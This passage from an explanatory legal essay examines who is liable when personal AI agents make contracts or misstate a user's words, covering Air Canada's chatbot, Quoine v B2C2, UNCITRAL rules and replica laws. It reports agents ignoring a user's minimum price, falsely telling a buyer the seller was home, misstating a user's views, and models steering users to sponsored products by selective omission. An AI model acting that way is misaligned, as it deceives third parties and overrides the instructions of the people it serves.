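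The guide also applies article 8 to interference by outsiders, so the article could help a user whose agent had been hijacked. Labelling the agent as software might also help, because a recipient who knows that software is writing has more reason to question a strange offer, and a court might expect the recipient to check it. In a country that adopted article 8, users would therefore have a reason to disclose their agents, even though they may lose trust by doing so.

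The guide assumes that the system's user is engaged in trade, but most people selling a desk are not. The 2025 model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts from the European Law Institute (ELI), a body that proposes legal reforms, come closer to covering personal agents. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026), a working draft that ELI has not yet approved, mentions those rules. Neither text is law, and a sale between two neighbours is not a consumer contract in the usual sense, because neither is a business.

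### An airline's chatbot and a trading program

Two cases often come up in discussions of AI agents, although both concerned businesses. The first is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. It suggested he could buy a ticket and apply for the lower bereavement fare afterwards. Employees later told him the airline did not allow this. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct policy.

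Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. According to Lerners, a Canadian law firm, the tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the site against another.

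Moffatt won because Air Canada had carelessly misinformed him, not because it had contracted to sell him a cheaper ticket. To prove negligent misrepresentation, he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it had negligently told him something untrue or misleading, and that he had lost money by relying on it. He had asked for $880. The tribunal awarded him $650.88 in damages, according to Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*.

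Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, considers the decision an incremental step from earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The law professor Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to other scholars, called it "a low-level decision" with rather superficial analysis. It does not bind courts in Ontario or even other tribunals in British Columbia. The duty of care also arose from the relationship between a company and its customer, so the case offers little guidance on dealings between two private people. But it is useful against anyone who tries to blame the software as though it were someone else.

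The second case, the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), involved much larger sums. B2C2 traded cryptocurrency on an exchange run by Quoine, using a program that set its prices. If the program lacked enough market data, it offered ether at a fallback price of 10 bitcoin each. In April 2017 a fault on the exchange cut off the usual prices. Quoine's system then automatically closed some customers' positions and bought ether for them from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms described completed trades as irreversible.

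Quoine argued that the trades rested on a mistake, because the customers would never have knowingly agreed to such prices. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that the court held Quoine liable, by four to one, for reversing the trades. According to Asia Law Network, the majority thought the mistake was about how the platform worked, not the terms of the contracts.

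The court also had to decide what B2C2 knew, when only its program took part in the trades. RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that the court looked at the programmer's knowledge, because a program of this type does only what it was programmed to do. It asked whether he knew that only a mistaken buyer would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he had set out to take advantage of this. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* adds that the court considered his knowledge from the time he wrote the program until the trades took place. The court found that he did not have the necessary knowledge. The dissenting judge, Jonathan Mance, would have asked how a reasonable trader would have seen the prices, and thought the error would have been obvious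 to such a trader.

The majority's method works poorly for a language model, which can produce different answers to the same message. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* discusses whose state of mind matters when such a system makes a contract without human involvement. Suppose Ruth accidentally lists her desk at £4, and Tom's agent works out that this must be a typing error and buys it immediately. Neither Tom nor the agent's developers know about the purchase. A court looking for a person who knew about the mistake would find nobody, even though the agent had described it in its reasoning.

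UNCITRAL considered a rule for inferring the user's state of mind in such cases from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user put it into operation. In the end, UNCITRAL left the matter to judges.

### The keyboard sale under Ontario law

Robb lives in Toronto, so Ontario law is the natural starting point, unless he and the buyer agreed otherwise through the platform's terms. Muse fits the province's definition of an electronic agent, which covers a program that responds to electronic documents without anyone reviewing the response at the time. Section 20 allows a program and a buyer to make a contract, so Robb could not use the program's involvement alone as a defence. A court would apply ordinary contract law to decide whether he agreed to this particular deal, because the Act does not settle that.

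The buyer would probably win on the accepted offer. He answered a listing on Robb's account, named a price, and received an acceptance and an address. He could not have known that Robb believed Muse would check with him. Section 21 would not help Robb either, because the buyer was the one dealing with another person's electronic agent, and the buyer made no error.

Robb could argue that he never intended to sell at that price. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* raises the question of whether applying the idea of intention to terms that an autonomous AI chooses by its own "judgement" stretches it too far. It quotes the legal scholar L. H. Scholz, who argues that vague instructions to software may not be enough to show the user's intention. This is a serious argument about what Robb meant, but accepting it would leave the buyer unprotected for a reason he couldn't have discovered. Robb had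 also accepted some risk. He said he "went into it like a guinea pig" (quoted in Sataua, 2026, *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house*).

Even if the buyer won, he would get little. A court would be unlikely to order Robb to hand over an ordinary keyboard, so the buyer could mainly claim any extra cost of buying a similar one, which may be nothing.

The outcome of Muse's mistake with the minimum price is less certain, because Muse apparently only suggested that Robb would take $100 less. A hint that a seller may be flexible is not usually an offer, and Robb could still refuse. If Muse had named a definite price and the buyer had accepted it, Robb would probably have had to honour it, because the buyer had no way of seeing the limit he had set for Muse. Article 8 wouldn't change this if Ontario adopted it. Robb could say that he didn't expect Muse to ignore an explicit limit, but a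 buyer would rarely realise from a $100 discount that something had gone wrong.

"Yep, I'm here!" is the hardest of the three to turn into a legal claim. The statement was false, and the buyer seems to have relied on it by waiting. But he had already arrived by then, so it can't have caused his journey, and he lost only about eleven more minutes. He would also have to show that a private seller owed him a duty of care over such a statement, and that Robb was careless in letting Muse answer unsupervised. *Moffatt* supports the view that Robb can't treat Muse as a separate person, but it doesn't support giving him the same duty to the buyer that an airline owes its customers. The buyer might have a stronger claim that Robb broke the contract by not being there for an agreed pickup.

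### Who should bear the loss?

Between the user and the recipient, the rules so far mostly place the risk on the user. If Ruth could cancel any deal by showing that her agent had misunderstood her, she could keep only the good bargains, and Tom would bear the losses caused by settings he had never seen. Ruth also chose the agent and benefits from its work. Meta tells Muse users that they can change the agent's access or disconnect a service at any time, which strengthens the argument that users control the risk.

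But that control is limited. Cheong and colleagues describe a chain of companies that train the model, host it and build the software around it. The user may have no contract with most of them and can't inspect their work. A user who sets a minimum price has been careful, and it seems unfair for the company whose agent ignored that limit to pay nothing.

The provider is also better placed to prevent the same mistake from happening to thousands of people, and what it tells users affects what they reasonably expect. PPC Land's *Meta puts an AI agent that buys things inside WhatsApp* reports that Meta promised a complete audit trail as well as approval requests. A user who relied on these promises has a better complaint than one who let an experimental program act without restrictions, although a standing permission such as "always allow" would weaken that complaint.

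These two views are compatible. The buyer could keep his bargain while the seller claimed the missing $100 from the provider. UNCITRAL's model law does not rule out such a claim, but it does not create one either. The seller would need a legal basis, proof of his instruction and proof that the agent broke it. The best evidence may be in logs on the provider's computers. Terms of service also often cap the provider's liability, require arbitration or rule out class actions, as *Agents Aren't Agents* notes, and few people would start a claim over $100.

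Cheong and colleagues therefore suggest shifting some of the burden of proof. If a company controls the relevant records, a court could presume against it unless it produced them. They also propose strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for defined kinds of harm. They cite the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive as a model that combines both. The directive covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not cover the loss from selling a desk too cheaply.

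Another proposal would treat the provider like an employer, who is liable for what employees do in the course of their work. Cheong and colleagues doubt that this would work, because courts decide such cases by asking questions such as whether the employee was serving a personal purpose, and an AI agent has no personal purposes separate from its job.

The recipient should sometimes bear the loss as well. If Tom knows he is dealing with software and it offers him a new desk for £4, he can ask Ruth before hiring a van. His position is much stronger if the price is ordinary and nothing suggests that an agent wrote the message. Article 8 makes roughly this distinction, which gives recipients a reason to check surprising offers without making them check every one.

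### Loyalty, care and the word "agent"

A human agent can bind the principal but also owes the principal duties. Cheong and colleagues focus on four of these duties, and Muse's mistakes in Robb's case illustrate three. An agent must obey lawful instructions, such as a minimum price, take reasonable care, for example before saying that someone is at home, and tell the principal what the principal would want to know, such as that a buyer is coming.

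The fourth duty, loyalty, would be harder to assess. A human agent generally can't act for two sides without the informed consent of both. If a buyer and a seller on Facebook Marketplace both used Muse, Meta would provide both agents and the marketplace. Cheong and colleagues also cite tests of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. The models did this by leaving things out or presenting the options selectively, without outright lies, so users would find it hard to notice.

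Proposals to impose such duties on technology companies are older than personal agents. In 2015 the law professor Jack Balkin argued that companies holding large amounts of personal data should owe their users duties like those of a financial adviser. Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later developed a duty of loyalty for digital platforms. Critics such as Lina Khan and David Pozen doubted the comparison, partly because a platform serves many people whose interests conflict. Cheong and colleagues think this objection is weaker for AI agents, which carry out open-ended tasks for a particular person.

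They nevertheless conclude that AI agents cannot currently meet these duties. The duty of care depends on what a competent member of a profession would do, and there is no such profession for AI agents. A model's account of its own reasoning may be inaccurate, which undermines the duty to keep the principal informed. The threat of a lawsuit also doesn't deter an agent from cheating a client as it would a broker, because the agent has no income or reputation to lose.

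Complete loyalty to the user could be dangerous. An agent that put its user's wishes above every other rule would help with fraud, and Ruth's agent would invent a rival buyer whenever she asked. A workable duty of loyalty would therefore have to fall on the provider and let the agent be honest with people like Tom.

Cheong and colleagues suggest looking at existing laws that divide duties among several parties. The US Investment Advisers Act of 1940 imposes duties on advisory firms, and California's Talent Agencies Act licenses agencies and prohibits some arrangements that would create conflicts of interest. A law for personal agents could similarly require a provider to disclose payments from sellers, enforce a user's spending limits and promptly report any agreement the agent makes. These requirements are easier to test than general loyalty because an inspector could check whether the software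 met each one.

*Agents Aren't Agents* warns that, until such duties exist, the word "agent" invites "misplaced reliance", because users may assume that the software is legally bound to look after their interests as a human agent would be. The paper argues this without measuring what users believe, but the marketing makes the mistake easy to understand. Someone who hires a broker to sell her house can usually claim compensation if he ignores her minimum price. If an AI agent ignores the same instruction, she may have to honour the sale and then discover from the terms of service that the company never promised to follow it.

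## What can a person do when an agent misstates their words or identity?

If Ruth has to sell Tom the desk for £40 after someone else has offered £60, she can calculate her loss. The false sentence about the parking plan cost her no money but misled a neighbour about her views. Her legal options depend mainly on whose system wrote it. She has several possible claims against a stranger who attributes false statements to her, but most of them are weak against the company that provides her own agent.

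### When the words come from a stranger

Suppose a group campaigning for the parking plan builds a chatbot that answers questions in the names of people on the street, and the chatbot tells visitors that Ruth supports the plan.

To win a defamation case in most American states, Ruth would have to prove that the group told somebody else something false about her, that it harmed her reputation, and that the group was at least careless about the truth. A public figure must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. In England and Wales, the statement must have caused serious harm to her reputation or be likely to. Ruth would lose because a false claim that she supported a parking plan wouldn't harm her reputation. She would have a much better case if the chatbot had quoted her as saying that disabled neighbours don't deserve reserved spaces.

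In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), a psychoanalyst sued over quotations he said a journalist had made up. The US Supreme Court explained that a false quotation can injure someone by attributing an untrue fact to them, or by making them look like a person who would say such a thing. But changing someone's words counts as a knowing falsehood only if it materially changes their meaning, so turning "leaning against" into "against" might not be enough. A jury later found for the journalist.

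The best-known American ruling on a chatbot concerns Mark Walters, a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist checked the claim and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for the company, partly because OpenAI's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact. A replica that passes as the real person carries no such warning, so whoever runs it would find this defence harder to use.

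Many American states recognise a privacy claim called false light, which does not require damage to reputation. The claimant must show that someone widely publicised a false picture of them, that a reasonable person would find it highly offensive, and that the publisher knew it was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a Democrat who signs a nomination petition without realising that the candidate is a Republican. If the organiser refuses to remove his name and keeps circulating the petition, the Democrat has a claim. Ruth's case is similar, but a court might not find a mistake about parking highly offensive. Some states, including Texas and Florida, reject the claim.

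The right of publicity covers the commercial use of a person's identity. Under section 3344 of California's Civil Code, people can claim at least $750 from anyone who knowingly uses their name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on products or in advertising without consent. The section exempts political campaigns, which might include this one. It better suits a case like Julia Angwin's against Grammarly's owner, because the company used her name in a product it sold. The quality of the advice matters much less, since a tool that reproduced Angwin's opinions perfectly would still have used her name without permission.

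### Accuracy as a data right

In the European Union, Ruth could instead use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and lets people demand corrections. The EU's Court of Justice decided in 2017 that personal data can include opinions and assessments as well as facts. A chatbot's claim that Ruth supports the plan would probably count as personal data, and she wouldn't have to show that it was offensive or hurt her reputation. The group would normally have a month to respond to her request. Exemptions for journalism and purely personal activities limit the right, so she couldn't use it against a neighbour who imitated her in a private chat.

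Correcting a database is easier than correcting a language model. The privacy group noyb reported in 2024 that OpenAI had told a public figure it could block answers that gave the wrong date of birth for him but could not correct them. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian whom ChatGPT had falsely described as having murdered two of his children. By then ChatGPT was searching the web for information about people and no longer repeated the story, but noyb argued that the false information might still be in the model.

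Compensation can also be modest. A Latvian consumer agency made a video in which a character imitated a well-known motoring journalist without his consent. In 2024 the Court of Justice accepted in his case that an apology can be enough compensation for non-financial harm if it makes up for the harm in full. An apology that also corrected the record might suit Ruth better than a small payment.

The Court of Justice has also put more responsibility on platforms. An unknown person had used a woman's photographs and phone number in an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace, falsely presenting her as offering sexual services. In December 2025 the court held that the marketplace was itself responsible under the GDPR for the personal data in such advertisements. Before publishing sensitive data, it had to check that the advertiser was the person the data described or had that person's consent.

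### Italy's right to personal identity

Italian courts protect a person's views more directly. In 1974 a judge in Rome ruled for a couple who supported divorce but whose photograph had appeared on a poster against it. The leading case, which the Court of Cassation decided in 1985, concerned the cancer specialist Umberto Veronesi. He had warned against smoking in general in an interview, but said that light cigarettes were less harmful. An advertisement for a cigarette brand then used his name and that remark.

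The court recognised a right to personal identity, which it described as an interest in not having others distort one's intellectual, political, social, religious, ideological or professional outlook. The advertisement misrepresented Veronesi by leaving out the rest of his position, even though he had made the remark and his honesty was not in question.

Under this test, Ruth could argue that a false report of her views on a local political question was enough by itself. She could still face objections based on freedom of expression, and a trivial error might not distort her outlook. Germany's Constitutional Court has also protected people against invented statements, including in a 1973 case about a made-up interview with the former wife of the Shah of Iran. But no American claim covers a harmless, non-commercial misstatement of opinion as clearly as the Italian right does.

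### Laws against digital replicas

Newer laws deal with digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of a person's appearance or voice.

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What it protects | Does it cover written opinions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | In force since July 2024 | Voice and likeness, and names in advertising | No |
| Illinois, amended Right of Publicity Act | In force since January 2025 | Voice, image and likeness in realistic replicas | No |
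| California, AB 1836 | In force since January 2025 | Voice and likeness of dead people whose identity has commercial value | No |
| California, AB 2602 | In force since January 2025 | People whose contracts allow replicas of their voice or likeness | No |
| US, NO FAKES Act | Bill, approved by a Senate committee in June 2026 | Everyone's voice and visual likeness | No |
| Denmark, copyright reform | Bill, introduced in October 2026 | Everyone's appearance and voice, and artists' performances | No |

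These laws protect a person's control over their face and voice, whether or not the message is accurate. They cover words only as part of a fake recording or image, so a deepfake video of Ruth stating her true opinion could violate them, while an email that invents an opinion for her would not.

The NO FAKES Act would create a federal right of this kind. Individuals and companies would be liable for producing or distributing an unauthorised replica (Donaldson, *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice*, 2026), and online platforms would have to remove such replicas (Roll Call, *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2026). The committee advanced the bill unanimously on 18 June, the latest step listed in LegiScan's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026). Nobody can rely on the right unless Congress passes the bill and the president signs it.

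Senator Marsha Blackburn presented the bill as protection against scammers and online predators in her office's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes it, arguing in *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship instead of targeting the real privacy harms of replicas. Quick removal would help someone whose clone was asking neighbours for money, but platforms could also take down lawful parody to avoid lawsuits.

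Someone turned a profile photograph of Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, into a video in which she appeared to speak, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). She mentioned another politician, Karsten Hønge, whose identity people had misused in hundreds of false posts about Greenland. The bill she introduced on 8 October would ban sharing realistic imitations of people without their consent.

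Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026) reports that the bill would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism, unless these amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others. Stampe wants the courts to decide where satire ends and admits this will be difficult.

Stampe's deepfake proposal has taken longer than planned. A draft by the Danish Ministry of Culture (2025) was due to take effect in March 2026, and a later version in July. Stampe now hopes the law will take effect in the new year. The 2025 draft also protected foreigners, and it covered private individuals as well as artists, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*. People would be able to report replicas to platforms as illegal content (European Commission IP Helpdesk, 2026). But large platforms would have to block them only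 in Denmark, so they could stay online elsewhere (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

### When the user's own agent is at fault

Ruth's agent told Tom that she was against the parking plan when she was only leaning against it. She would have a weak defamation claim, because the statement doesn't harm her reputation. Consent is also a defence, and she gave the agent permission to write from her account. She might argue that she never agreed to false statements, but then she would have to explain why she let it send messages she hadn't read.

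The other claims don't fit well either. A false light claim requires wide publicity, and this message went to one neighbour. The company's agent signed the message with her name, but she had agreed to that, and the company wasn't using her name to advertise anything. If the agent had instead phoned Tom using a clone of her voice that she had authorised, the replica laws would be little help.

A more serious mistake could damage her reputation, such as telling her employer that she had been convicted of fraud. She would still have to show that the company was at fault, and the company may have warned her in its terms to expect mistakes. Under OpenAI's American terms from late 2024, users should check output for accuracy, and the company's liability is capped at $100 or what the customer paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. Such terms don't bind Tom, but the agent didn't misrepresent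 him.

Data protection law is more promising. Its exemption for personal activities may cover Ruth, but it doesn't cover a company that supplies the means for those activities. Ruth could require the company to correct a false note about her. Under Article 19 of the GDPR, an organisation that corrects personal data must also tell everyone it disclosed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort, so in principle the company might have to tell Tom.

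The company could object that it handled the message only on her instructions, and that she disclosed the data herself. In this case the note was accurate anyway, and the mistake is in the message in Tom's inbox. An Italian court might find that the message distorted her personal identity, but it would also have to decide how much of the distortion she caused herself.

### Product and consumer law

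Product liability avoids some of these problems. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, the injured person doesn't have to prove that the company was careless, and the company can't use its terms to exclude liability. But the directive covers only the kinds of harm it lists. According to its preamble, privacy infringements, discrimination and purely financial losses don't by themselves make a company liable under the directive.

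| Law | Harm it covers | Example involving an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Revised EU Product Liability Directive | Death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property, and lost or corrupted data not used for work | An agent tells a clinic that its user has no allergies, and a drug makes her ill |
| EU Digital Content Directive | A digital service that falls short of its contract or of what consumers can reasonably expect | An agent keeps contradicting views its user has asked it to store |
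| American consumer protection law | Mainly money lost through misleading claims about a product | A company falsely advertises that its agent never sends anything without approval |
| GDPR | Financial or other harm caused by a breach of data protection rules | A company refuses to correct a false note, and the agent repeats it to an employer |

Ruth's embarrassment in front of Tom is not among the kinds of damage covered by the product liability directive. She could bring a claim if a false message led to diagnosed depression, but she would have to prove that the software was defective and had caused the illness. The directive also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so users of a home-built agent may have nobody to sue. In the United States, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot proceed in 2025, but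 that case concerned a teenager's death.

Consumer law is better suited to an agent that does its job badly. Under the Digital Content Directive, the user can ask the company to fix the service, then seek a price reduction or end the contract. The company can't lower the expected standard with only a general warning in its terms, because the consumer has to accept a specific shortcoming expressly and separately. These remedies would get Ruth a better agent or some of her subscription back, but wouldn't change what Tom believes. Compensation for other harm depends on national law.

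American regulators can act against exaggerated marketing. DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the Federal Trade Commission accused it of never testing whether its service performed as well as a human lawyer. A similar case against the maker of a personal agent would depend on what the company had promised about the agent's accuracy.

### When consent runs out

Ruth's permission may no longer be appropriate once her circumstances change. Suppose she leaves the design firm, but the agent that answered for her while she was away keeps advising Omar. The firm may have a right to keep her old work, but it has a weaker case for presenting new answers as hers, since she no longer speaks for the firm and had no part in them.

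Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. If Ruth withdraws hers, that does not make earlier uses unlawful or take back answers her colleagues have already read. The firm may say that it relied on its legitimate interest in keeping knowledge and never on her consent, because employees often can't refuse freely. Ruth could then object to that use, and argue that a system which tells Omar what "Ruth thinks" is inaccurate once she has left.

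California's AB 2602 prevents some of these disputes by making some contract terms on digital replicas unenforceable. It applies when the replica would replace work the person would otherwise have done in person, the contract doesn't describe the intended uses in reasonable detail, and neither a lawyer nor a union represented the person. The law covers only voice and likeness, so it wouldn't apply to a text-only agent trained on Ruth's emails.

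The same difficulty arises when a person changes their mind but not their job. Ruth can delete a dated note about the parking plan, but if a company has trained a model on years of her messages, there may be no single entry to remove. The agent may also correctly report what she thought in March, but to avoid misrepresenting her in December, it would have to give the date of that view or ask her again.

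Most of these claims end at death. In common-law countries, relatives generally can't sue for defamation of a dead person, and the GDPR covers only the living, although Denmark's own data protection law continues to apply for ten years after death. Replica rights last longer. California's last for 70 years after death and Tennessee's for at least ten, and the earlier Danish draft proposed 50. Heirs who hold these rights can stop strangers from using the dead person's voice, but they can also license it, generally without having to show that the person would have agreed with the new words. Under American agency law, a human agent's authority ends once the agent learns that the principal has died, but software may keep answering messages until somebody switches it off.

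### Christopher Pelkey's statement

Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey, a 37-year-old army veteran, during a road-rage confrontation in Chandler, Arizona, in November 2021. At Horcasitas's sentencing hearing in May 2025, Pelkey's family played a video in which an AI version of Pelkey addressed the court. His sister, Stacey Wales, had written the words, and her husband and a friend had recreated Pelkey's face and voice.

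The figure introduced itself as an AI recreation. It told Horcasitas, "In another life, we probably could have been friends", and said it believed in forgiveness. Wales has said that she had not forgiven Horcasitas herself but thought her brother would have. Judge Todd Lang praised the video and said he thought the forgiveness he heard in it was genuine. He then sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years for manslaughter, a year more than the prosecution had requested. The defence lawyer filed notice of appeal within hours and expected the appeal court to consider whether the judge had improperly relied on the video.

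There is a good case for letting the family show the video. Arizona gives the families of homicide victims a right to be heard at sentencing, and the jury had already reached its verdict. Nobody in court could have thought Pelkey had recorded the message. Wales had known him all her life and wrote something that differed from her own feelings, which suggests she was trying to represent him faithfully. Relatives regularly tell judges what a dead person was like. The video made Pelkey more vivid, but it didn't ask for a harsher sentence.

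The argument against the video is that the judge could learn from its label how it was made, but not whether its message was true. Pelkey never had the chance to decide whether he forgave the man who killed him. People who believe in forgiveness don't always forgive, and the defence could not ask him what he meant. Pelkey's face and voice may have given his sister's conclusion more weight than it would have had in her own words. The longer sentence doesn't prove that the video influenced the judge, but the judge's remarks show that he took the forgiveness expressed in it seriously.

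The objection to the first-person form is stronger, because the family did not need that form to convey what they knew. Wales could have shown real recordings of her brother, described his faith and said, "I believe Chris would have forgiven you." The judge would then have heard the same opinion from someone who held it and could explain why.
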